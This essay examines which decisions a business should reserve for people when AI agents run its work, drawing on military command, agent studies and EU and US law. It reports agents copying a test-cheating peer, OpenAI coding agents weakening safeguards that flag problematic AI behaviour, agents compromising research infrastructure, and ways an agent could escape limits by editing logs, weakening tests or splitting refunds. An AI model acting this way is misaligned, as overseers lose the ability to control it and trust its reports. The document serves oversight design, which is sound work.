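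Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one agent planted in each network always cheated. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. After three rounds, cheating had reached 30% where honest agents stayed silent and 12% where they posted warnings. But the cheating did not persist on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

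Most of these agents ran on a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the percentages will not transfer to refunds or supplier orders. Models also differ, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But something similar could easily happen at the retailer. If one agent splits a large refund into three to stay under its limit, and the payment system lets it through, every other agent can learn from the log that this works. Soldiers also learn which rules nobody enforces, but usually more slowly than agents that can read a log.

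### Diffused responsibility in agent teams

Agents can also do harm by keeping too strictly to their own jobs. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine on the same model. The team had a project manager and eight coders who could not message one another. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but it could not do both. Its safety score was the share of cases it caught.

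Programs by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents scored on average 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other Claude models and 5 or less with two weaker ones. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. A principal who has tested one agent therefore can't predict how a team of its copies will behave.

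The researchers had another model read the transcripts. Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had noticed. Across all five models, these behaviours statistically account for 84% of the sepsis gap, but only 16% of the gap on the recommender. The researchers observed the behaviours but did not assign them, so these figures don't prove that the behaviours caused the gaps.

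Several obvious remedies, including peer review, review with a safety checklist in mind, and a group chat, were unreliable. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety did not close the sepsis gap either. The best remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task, the lead alone raised the average score by 26 points, slightly more than the gap, and the lead and specification together raised it by 32. On the recommender task, the lead alone made almost no difference on average, but the two together closed about two-thirds of the gap.

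All five models were Anthropic's, and a higher safety score is not necessarily better, since a program that treats every patient gets a perfect one. Even so, the coders mostly stayed inside their assigned modules, whereas Prussian commanders at Spicheren went to help without orders. Armies train officers to act on trouble outside their own job, but with agents it seems safer to name one as safety lead and give it that duty. The principal still answers for the result, because the safety lead is only another agent.

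### From too little information to too little attention

Moltke delegated partly because he could not see what his subordinates saw. A person overseeing AI agents can record every message, payment and file change, but that is more than anyone can read.

Armies have already given commanders far more information, and many commanders responded by taking decisions back. Singer's *Tactical Generals* (2009) describes a four-star general who proudly spent two hours watching drone footage of one compound, then ordered the strike and chose the size of the bomb. Singer asks who was doing the general's job in the meantime. Junior officers could have watched the compound, but they could not have settled questions of strategy for him. One of the retailer's managers also has only two hours a day for review.

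Detailed information can mislead as well as distract. Singer recounts that during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, General Tommy Franks looked at an electronic map, saw no Iraqi units near some of his own, decided that his troops were idle, and berated the commander of his land forces. Those troops were in one of the hardest fights of the invasion, against groups too small for the map to show. Roger McDermott, in Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem*, sees the same danger in Ukraine, where an icon shows a company's position but may not show whether its leader has slept in the last two days.

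In C4ISRNET's *Will new Army network tech lead to more or less micromanagement* (2019), a platoon leader said that during a 2017 exercise, officers far above the platoon messaged individual soldiers to ask why they weren't moving. According to a US Army summary, Major Salvatore Corrado's 2025 thesis argues that commanders who watch live data feel compelled to step in when events differ slightly from what they expected, and that their subordinates get out of the habit of making decisions. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* cites research in which decisions improved with more information up to a point, then got worse. It recommends condensing what is sent up to the commander and keeping what is sent down short.

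In *The Micromanagement Myth and Mission Command*, Lamb (2020) thinks the worry about micromanagement has gone too far. Lamb reviewed civilian oversight of US military operations since the Second World War and found that too little oversight did far more harm than too much. Fear of micromanaging also seems to have stopped senior officers in Iraq and Afghanistan from making brigades adopt tactics that plainly worked. Lamb argues that superiors should intervene when their wider view lets them see a risk to the whole enterprise, not because they used to do the subordinate's job.

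Singer relies heavily on frustrated officers, who may be reluctant to mention the times a general's call saved them. Lamb's historical evidence is mainly about presidents and their civilian advisers. Even so, their advice is compatible. A manager who happens to notice an odd refund has little reason to step in, but has good reason to do so when three agents are about to order the same stock.

Some of the usual objections to micromanagement don't apply to agents. An agent doesn't resent being overruled, and it doesn't need practice making decisions to prepare for promotion, as a junior officer does. The main drawbacks are that micromanaging takes up the manager's scarce attention and that the manager, seeing only part of the situation, may make worse decisions.

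People need to make some decisions before agents start work. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Elise Annett and James Giordano argue that approving only the last step, which managers might do to save attention, comes too late because the machine's earlier choices have already narrowed the options. For example, if agents have bought 20,000 umbrellas, a manager who must approve the sale price has little left to decide. Annett and Giordano would build the commander's intent into the software as constraints and weightings, but they report no test of the idea.

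### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from officers | Verdict | What it means for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Give the purpose and limits, and leave the method free | Carries over | Write down the local knowledge an officer would already have |
| Ask for a brief-back | Carries over | It is cheap enough to use far more often |
| Put large powers in writing | Carries over | Say what the agent should do if nobody answers |
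| Step in when a wider view shows a risk | Carries over | Look for clashes between agents, not odd single actions |
| Give more freedom to the more competent | Needs changing | Test each kind of task, and test again as the agent's memory grows |
| Expect subordinates to act on trouble outside their job | Needs changing | Give one agent that duty and the authority to carry it out |
| Let colleagues catch one another's mistakes | Needs changing | Use different models or fixed rules as checks, and don't let bad work pass as accepted |
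| Build trust in both directions | Fails | Rely on evidence and limits |
| Hold subordinates answerable | Fails | A person answers for everything the agents do |
| Delegate because the superior cannot see | Fails | Delegate because the superior cannot read it all |
| Avoid micromanagement to protect morale and experience | Fails | Avoid it to save attention |

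## Listing an operation's decisions and choosing which to reserve

Before the retailer can reserve any decisions, it needs to know which ones its agents are making. Most of these decisions don't appear in the log of the agents' 10,000 daily actions.

Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and attaches a photograph. Before paying, the agent decides that the customer wants a refund rather than another lamp, that the photograph is good enough evidence, that four earlier claims from the same address don't matter, that the full price is the right amount, and that the payment closes the case. The log records only the $38 payment. Decisions not to act are even harder to find. If the agent had suspected fraud and decided it wasn't worth reporting, the log would look the same.

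### From actions to decisions

One way to identify the decisions is to read what the agents wrote while they worked. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and recorded whether the person or the agent made each one. It also separated planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

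The retailer could do the same with a few hundred of its own transcripts, though a transcript can leave out an agent's real reasons. It should expect a different split, because Anthropic studied only sessions in which somebody gave instructions as the work went on. The retailer's agents mostly run by themselves, so they make the planning decisions when nobody is there to do it.

Some planning decisions are easy to miss, starting with what to aim for. Suppose a kettle costs the retailer $20. At $30 it sells 100 a week, for $3,000 in revenue and $1,000 in profit. At $25 it sells 130, for $3,250 in revenue and $650 in profit. An agent should charge $25 if told to maximise revenue and $30 if told to maximise profit. An agent told only to "price competitively" has to choose between these aims, and its managers may never learn that it made this choice.

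Decisions about aims also take up very little text. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorted the output of the company's coding agents using a list of research activities from the research group Epoch AI. The first group on that list, "Decide", covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. High-level planning was a minimal share of what the agents wrote. This is weak evidence that the agents decided little, since an agent can drop a whole product range in one sentence.

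Agents also decide which sources to consult as they work. Richard and colleagues point out that agents build their own information environment this way. If an ordering agent starts to rely on a website that predicts fashion trends, every later order depends on that choice, but the log will contain only the orders.

Someone must also decide what counts as a success, a failure or an exception. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), AI agents proposed small experiments based on recent papers about language models and named in advance the result each experiment had to reach. Four of the proposals tested much the same idea, and the AI reviewers judged that all four results supported it. Three of these proposals required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed. For the retailer, an agent allowed to define "damaged" or "late" largely controls who gets a refund,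 even if a manager wrote the refund policy.

Finally, small steps can add up to a large commitment. An ordering agent with a limit of $5,000 per order can place sixty $4,000 orders for garden furniture and commit the retailer to $240,000 without reaching its limit. No single order involves a decision about the total, so the retailer has to list the total as a separate decision and keep track of it.

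The list could easily grow too long to use, so it helps to group decisions that deserve the same treatment. Refunds for lamps and refunds for kettles can go in one group, but "refunds" as a whole is too broad because it includes both paying a routine claim and inventing a new exception.

### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

The best-known reason to reserve a decision is that nobody can undo it. Arrow and Fisher showed why this matters in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered a planner who could either develop a piece of land or preserve it. The planner would later learn more about the benefits of each, but could use that knowledge only if the land was still undeveloped. Preserving it therefore had an extra value, now usually called option value or quasi-option value. Even a planner with no dislike of risk would develop too readily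 by ignoring this value. Henry independently reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

A small example shows how this works for an agent. Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise. Acting now is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

Now suppose a check costs 1 and finds every error, so that the bad action never happens. Checking first is worth

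0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5.

Keeping the option to stop is therefore worth 4 more than acting at once, even after paying for the check. If the retailer could instead undo an error for 2, acting at once would be worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 2 = 9.4.

The check would then waste 0.9. The agent is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, and only the harm from a mistake has changed.

In general, let *p* be the probability of an error, *G* the gain, *L* the loss from an error, and *c* the cost of a perfect check. Acting now is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, and checking first is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *c*. Checking is better whenever *pL* is greater than *c*. With an error rate of 5% and a check that costs 1, the check pays for itself if a mistake would cost more than 20. The gain drops out, so a very profitable action doesn't deserve a check merely because it is profitable. (Real reviewers miss some errors,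 which makes their checks worth less.)

The figure of 9.4 also assumes that the retailer learns of mistakes without looking for them. If it has to spend 1 on an audit after each action to find them, acting first is worth only 8.4, slightly less than checking first. A customer who was wrongly refused a refund will usually complain, but one who wrongly received a refund probably won't, so the retailer may never reverse that mistake even though it could.

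Jeff Bezos popularized a similar distinction in a letter to Amazon's shareholders published in 2016. He called some decisions one-way doors, which a company should go through slowly and after consultation. Most decisions are two-way doors, which a person or small group with good judgment can go through quickly because they can come back. Bezos worried mainly that large companies become slow by treating two-way doors as one-way doors. A retailer that sends every price change to a manager would make this mistake.

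Many decisions become harder to reverse over time. The retailer can correct a wrong price after a minute at almost no cost, but after an hour it may have sold 3,000 televisions at that price. To judge how reversible a price change is, the retailer needs to know both how quickly somebody would notice an error and how easily they could correct it.

Waiting can also be irreversible. If a supplier stops taking Christmas orders at midnight, an agent that waits until morning for approval can no longer order. Option value favours whichever choice leaves more choices open, which is sometimes acting. In the example above, if waiting for the check cuts the gain from 10 to 5, checking first is worth 0.95 × 5 − 1 = 3.75, which is less than the 4.5 from acting at once.

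By these sums, a second model or a fixed rule would do as well as a human checker if it found the same errors at the same cost. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to check before acting, but whether a person should do the checking depends on other considerations.

### Other reasons to reserve a decision

The size of a possible harm and the number of people it affects matter even when the retailer could eventually repair the harm. A wrong refund costs $38. A wrong rule that adds 40 cents to the delivery charge on 6,000 parcels a day takes $2,400 a day from customers, and hardly anyone will complain about so small a charge. Expected values also become misleading for very large losses. The calculation above treats a loss of 100 as ten times as bad as missing a gain of 10, which is reasonable for refunds but wrong for an injury or a loss that would close the business. When a decision could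 do that much harm, there is also a moral reason for the person accountable for it to make it themselves, as Marquet believed about firing weapons.

Some choices have no right answer. If the retailer has 200 heaters left in a cold week, it could sell them to whoever orders first, sell them to whoever pays most, or limit each household to one. More data would show what each rule leads to, but not which result is fairest. A manager can't test an agent on such choices in the usual way, because there are no agreed correct answers to compare the agent's answers with.

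People seem reluctant to hand over choices of this kind. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured the values of 121 people and gave them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with their children. Three AI advisors responded to each dilemma. One matched the participant's values in both its recommendation and its reasons, one only in its recommendation, and one only in its reasons.

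Participants most often sought advice from the advisor that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision (40% of choices). When they then considered new tasks, they rejected all three advisors in 12% of choices about which one to consult and 38% of choices about which one to let act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical and personal, and reluctance to delegate doesn't prove that an agent would choose badly. But the study shows that agreement on an answer can hide disagreement about reasons. A manager who approves an agent's plan for the heaters because the result looks fair may still be surprised by its plan for the next shortage.

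Changes to an agent's goal or permissions need different treatment, because every other limit depends on them. A refund limit doesn't constrain an agent that can raise it. An agent can also escape its limits if it can edit the log, weaken the tests that its work must pass, or create a second agent with wider access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions an OpenAI incident report from October, according to which two of the company's internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An agent might do this without wanting more power. For example, a coding agent asked to speed up a system might remove a monitor that was slowing it down.

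A decision may also affect parts of the business that the agent can't see. A marketing agent could sensibly plan a large promotion for the weekend the warehouse is moving to a new building. Someone who knows about both plans should make or review that decision. This could be a coordinating agent if it receives both plans, but at most companies a manager is more likely to hear about the move.

Finally, a decision may arise in circumstances where no one has tested the agent. Richard and colleagues explain that test results support a claim about a system in use only as far as the system, conditions and measures in the test match those in real work. They doubt that anyone can currently support a broad claim that an agent is safe to use, but they think narrower claims are possible, including claims about performance within a "mission envelope" of specified conditions.

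The retailer could limit its refund agent to, for example, domestic orders under $200, in languages the retailer has tested, on days with fewer than 600 claims. All other claims would go to a manager. One advantage of measurable limits over telling the agent to ask about anything unusual is that a simple rule can enforce them even when the agent doesn't notice that its situation is new. But they can be too crude, since a courier strike might produce fewer than 600 claims a day and still confuse the agent.

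The law also reserves some decisions for people regardless of these tests. The tests overlap with the US Army's factors for deciding how tightly to control subordinates, but they more clearly separate decisions that need a person from decisions that need a good check. Choices about values, goals and permissions belong to the principal, however good the agents are, because these choices determine what the agents are for and what they may do. For irreversible actions, effects on other units and untested conditions, the retailer needs whichever reviewer is most likely to catch a mistake. That reviewer is often a person, at least until somebody has tested the alternatives.

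### Reasons to delegate a decision

A refund agent has read the customer's whole correspondence, while a manager with three minutes for the case has read the agent's summary. The agent usually knows the details of a case better. Managers often know more about the wider business, but they can write most of that down in advance.

Urgency favours delegation when waiting for a review would do more harm than the review is expected to prevent. If a fraud agent has to wait until morning to block a stolen card, the thief could keep using it overnight.

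The retailer also has reason to delegate frequent decisions, because the two managers have only four hours a day between them. But an agent may still make a frequent decision badly. If a frequent decision is also dangerous, the retailer should look for a rule that settles most cases in advance, add an automated check, or stop offering whatever makes the decision necessary.

Delegation also makes sense when a manager's judgment would add nothing because they know only what the agent has told them, have no special skill in the subject, and are not choosing between values. For example, if a manager who can't read code has to approve a software release, the approval does little except delay the release and record who approved it.

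How much a person adds seems to depend on how well they know the subject. In Anthropic's data, people whom Claude rated as novices at their task achieved success that could be verified from the transcript in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. The comparison accounts for differences in the type and value of the work, but Claude judged both the expertise and the outcome, so its ratings may partly reflect how confident people sounded. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate. If that holds elsewhere, managers need a working knowledge of the decisions they reserve, but not leading expertise.

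### Competence depends on the type of decision

Whether human judgment adds anything also depends on how good the agent is at that type of decision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report under that title, published in November, is useful because a single company measured its agents across many kinds of real work. According to EconoTimes' summary of its estimates, between August and mid-October agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

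OpenAI also estimated success by the length of the task. For work that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 23% of tasks unaided in March and 46% in October. The rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents, so some of the improvement could come from better delegation. The figures are still nearly as useful to a manager, who wants to know how often delegated work succeeds. But a manager who relied on the 46% would trust agents too little with monitoring and far too much with serving code.

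Recent studies of research judgment at first seem to contradict each other. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so the best model did only slightly better than guessing. Newer models did no better in a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November 2026, where two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

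Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal*, published in October 2026, makes models look much more capable. It compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 researchers, many of them recently at leading companies and universities, on eight open-ended AI research tasks that required designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. At least two researchers attempted each task, after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading in the field. The researchers could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts.

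The two studies tested different kinds of judgment. In *TasteVal*, a model works toward a fixed goal and can use the score from each experiment to choose the next one. In *TASTE*, a model judges proposals before anyone has tried them, and its judgments are compared with expert opinion. The experts may be wrong about some of the pairs, so a low score is clearer evidence of disagreement with experts than of bad judgment.

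Kanke avoided part of this problem by having every proposed experiment carried out, including those the agents ranked last. Across seven papers, six models proposed 415 experiments, and AI judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new. An agent's first choice was the most valued experiment more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the experiment the agent had written down first. Seven papers may have been too few to reveal a modest advantage, and the judges were also models. Still, a manager should not assume that an agent with good ideas can tell which of them is best.

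Models may also approve too much. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.3 70B recognised every proposal that experts considered sound but only 5% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 56% of the unsound proposals but only 74% of the sound ones. That model is now old, and newer ones may do better. The retailer should still test how often an agent rejects bad plans, because an agent that approves everything will seem reliable in a week when every plan is good.

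At the retailer, choosing which price to try next is a *TasteVal* kind of decision, since sales figures arrive within a day and the agent can correct itself. Choosing which product range to launch next year is closer to *TASTE*, because results take months, so the agent gets little feedback and a manager has little evidence that it chooses well. The retailer could reasonably delegate the pricing decision and reserve the product range decision, while asking agents for ideas on both.

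AI companies seem to draw a similar line in their own work. According to Kanke, METR assessed the risks of agents inside four frontier labs in 2026 and saw no sign that any lab left its research agenda or budget to the agents. OpenAI wrote in September that people still choose what it researches and which ideas and results to follow up. People also decide when to scale up, pause or release a system. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also stopped one type of training on its latest models for two weeks.

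These companies already let AI lead some of their work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Companies that delegate this much have had many chances to hand over agendas and budgets too.

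The labs' practice doesn't prove that they are right, since they may keep these decisions out of habit or because executives like making them. The division of work between people and agents may also be changing. The Rundown AI also reports that OpenAI staff criticised the agents' research judgment and said people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas that the company examined. But they also said its coding agent had helped produce important insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last. If agents come to supply most of the ideas, people could still set the agenda but choose only among options that agents have prepared.

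### The retailer's ten decisions

The table applies the tests to ten decisions. Routine refunds, reorders and small price changes would make up nearly all of the 10,000 daily actions, so the retailer can reserve several of the other decisions without overwhelming its managers.

| Decision | Reasons to reserve | Reasons to delegate | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a refund that fits the policy | Money is hard to recover, but amounts are small | Volume, knowledge of the case | Agent |
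| Decide what counts as an exception to the refund policy | Value choice, affects many customers | Agents see new kinds of claim first | Manager, using cases that agents collect |
| Close a customer's account | Serious for the customer, who may never return | Agent has read the full history | Manager |
| Reorder a regular product | Orders can add up | Volume, knowledge of stock | Agent, up to a running total |
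| Set a season's total spending on a product | Large, hard to reverse, uses cash that others need | Agents can forecast demand | Manager |
| Choose which forecasts the ordering agents use | Affects every order, may invalidate earlier tests | Agents can quickly compare past accuracy | Manager approves sources, agents choose among them |
| Change a price within a tested range | Little, if somebody notices errors quickly | Volume, urgency, fast feedback | Agent |
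| Choose what prices should aim for, including in a shortage | Value choice, change of goal | Shortages develop quickly | Manager sets the rule, agents apply it |
| Repair a live fault in the website | Affects every unit, may be unlike anything tested | Urgency, knowledge of the code | Agent may restore the old version, manager approves new code |
| Change an agent's limits, tools or logs | Weakens every other limit | Saves a little time | Manager |

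Counting the reasons on each side would give bad results, because some matter much more than others. The only reason to reserve changes to an agent's limits is that an agent that could change them could override the other decisions in the table, and that reason is enough. For reversible, low-value actions, several minor concerns together may still not justify a manager's time.

For two of the decisions, there are strong reasons both to reserve them for a person and to leave them to an agent. One is pricing in a shortage. Suppose a storm cuts off power across a region, and by evening demand for torches has tripled. The pricing agent calculates that it could raise the price from $12 to $30. A higher price would leave some torches for people who need them badly enough to pay, and it would help cover the cost of emergency deliveries. It would also price out poorer customers and anger many others.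 This is a value choice, so it belongs to a manager, but it has to be made before the stock runs out overnight.

The conflict mostly disappears if the manager decides before there is a storm. A rule might limit emergency price rises to 10% and sales to two torches per household, subject to any local law on price gouging. The agents could then apply it to any product within minutes. A rule written months ahead will suit some emergencies badly, and the retailer might sell out at $13.20 when it could have charged more. With 400 torches in stock, the most it could lose this way is 400 × $16.80, or $6,720, assuming all would have sold at $30. That loss seems acceptable in return for having a person make the decision.

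The other hard case is a fault in the website. At two in the morning, the checkout page starts showing some customers other people's addresses. Each minute of delay does harm that can't be undone. The agent has found the fault and written code to fix it, but a mistake in that code could stop payments, refunds and stock updates at once. OpenAI's low success rate for serving code is a reason to be careful, although the retailer's software is different. If the retailer reserves the whole decision for a manager, the leak continues until the manager wakes up, but delegating all of it to the agent risks a second failure that affects every part of the business.

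The retailer can split this decision by how easily it could undo each step. The agent may take down the page or restore the last working version, and a manager decides in the morning whether to release the new code. The Rundown AI describes a similar division at Anthropic, where Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. If the retailer takes $3,000 an hour overnight, closing the checkout for six hours would put up to $18,000 of sales at risk, though some customers would come back. Restoring the old version would avoid most of that loss, but only if it still works with the current customer database, which somebody needs to test before the agent has to rely on it.

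## Decisions that law and official policy already reserve

Laws and official policies already determine who makes some of the retailer's ten decisions, though fewer than the phrase "human oversight" suggests. The retailer can assign the rest itself. Some rules reserve a decision for a person, so the action cannot go ahead until that person acts. Others require only that a person be able to intervene, and still others make a person accountable for the result.

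### The EU AI Act

The best-known human oversight duty is in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. The Act's high-risk list would cover an agent that screened applicants for warehouse jobs, but it does not include refund and pricing agents.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

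- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

These are all abilities, and none obliges the overseer to approve anything. The Commission's text of *Article 26* adds a duty for deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A clerk who has a stop button but no permission to press it would not qualify. Neither article states how many outputs the overseer must look at.

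One paragraph of Article 14 does reserve a decision for humans, in remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This legal approval gate is unusually precise about who must check what. However, it covers only the identification, not what the deployer then does to the person. If EU or national lawmakers consider the two-person rule disproportionate, they can also drop it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone losing their freedom.

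Article 26 partly fills this gap for the police. Officers who use such a system on recorded footage may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on its output. To search for a particular suspect, they also generally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours at the latest.

None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption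 may not last long for agents, because companies often replace the underlying model.

### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU data protection law that has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This reserves such decisions for humans by default, with exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, a human is required to intervene only if the person asks, and the person also has the right to give their own view and contest the result.

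The article identifies decisions by their effect, so a designer has to judge which ones it covers. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Refusing a $38 refund probably isn't covered, but closing the account of a customer who depends on the retailer for medical supplies might be.

Under guidance that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a decision can still be "solely" automated if a person just clicks "approve" at the end. Human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and the person has the authority and competence to change the decision.

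Decisions are harder to classify when a person makes them but relies on a machine's score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving their score, and SCHUFA maintained that it had only supplied a number. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, applicants would have had no protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have been required to explain it.

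The ruling depends on the difference between *formal authority*, the right to decide, and *real authority*, effective control over what is decided. The lender had formal authority, but the score largely determined its decisions. The same could happen in a chain of agents. Suppose one agent rates customers for fraud, and a manager signs the closure of every account rated above 90. A court could well find that the rating was the decision. The ruling set no threshold for "strongly". A company that can show how often its managers depart from the rating, and why, would be in a better position than one that can show only their signatures.

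The wording of Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. Anyone relying on that exception should check the current text.

### Autonomous weapons

US policy on autonomous weapons calls for human judgment, but it does not seem to reserve every decision to use force for humans. The current policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. According to the department's summary, the design of these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government told UN talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. An article in War on the Rocks points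 out that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon. The article places the human's role in authorising force before the weapon is deployed. On this reading, a commander could comply without ever seeing the individual targets.

The directive is more exact about the earlier decision to develop and field an autonomous weapon. Unless an exemption applies, named senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. The equivalent for the retailer would be to have people decide whether to introduce a pricing agent, then let the agent set the prices.

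The SCHUFA problem arises here too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the directive's definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. An operator who accepts nearly every target that software recommends has still formally selected those targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would bring more of the software under review.

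The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the 2023 version appears to be the latest public text. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego feared a rushed rewrite could weaken safeguards, including limits on where a weapon may operate and the ability to terminate its use.

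The memorandum requires "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also keeps commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties and privacy, but it does not reserve for humans the decision to use force.

Some senators want firmer rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a committee draft of the annual defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require systems that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Senator Mark Kelly introduced a separate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. A statute would be harder to loosen than a directive that the department can rewrite itself. But "appropriate" would be no clearer in a statute, and the department may not follow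 its own rules. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reports a congressional watchdog's finding that military AI projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines.

### Nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement identifies a reserved decision more plainly than the directive does, but it is a political statement with no means of verification, and it doesn't define where the decision begins. Suppose software interprets the radar warnings, estimates the damage and drafts three options, and a president has six minutes to choose one. The president still makes the final decision, but the software has shaped nearly everything he or she knows about it.

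A framework issued with a US national security memorandum in October 2024 barred agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. That December, Congress stated in the annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such decisions requires positive human action.

The White House's 2026 memorandum rescinded the 2024 one "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The 2026 memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, though it provides for a classified annex. The policy in the defence act does not depend on either memorandum, but it covers carrying out an order more clearly than the warnings and advice that lead to one.

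### Singapore's guidance on agents

Most of these rules predate the widespread use of AI agents. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a voluntary framework specifically for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It advises organisations to define checkpoints at which an agent needs a person's approval, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions such as deleting data or making payments. It also recommends training the people who give approval and auditing whether their oversight still works.

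This is more useful to a designer than Article 14 because it covers when an agent should stop as well as what the overseer must be able to do. The organisation still has to choose the checkpoints. The retailer could not have a checkpoint for every payment, so it would need a threshold, which the framework does not supply.

| Rule | What it names | If no person acts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
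| AI Act, Article 14 in general | Abilities an overseer must have | The system carries on | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 on remote identification | Confirming a match | Nobody may act on the match, unless an exception applies | Applies from December 2027 |
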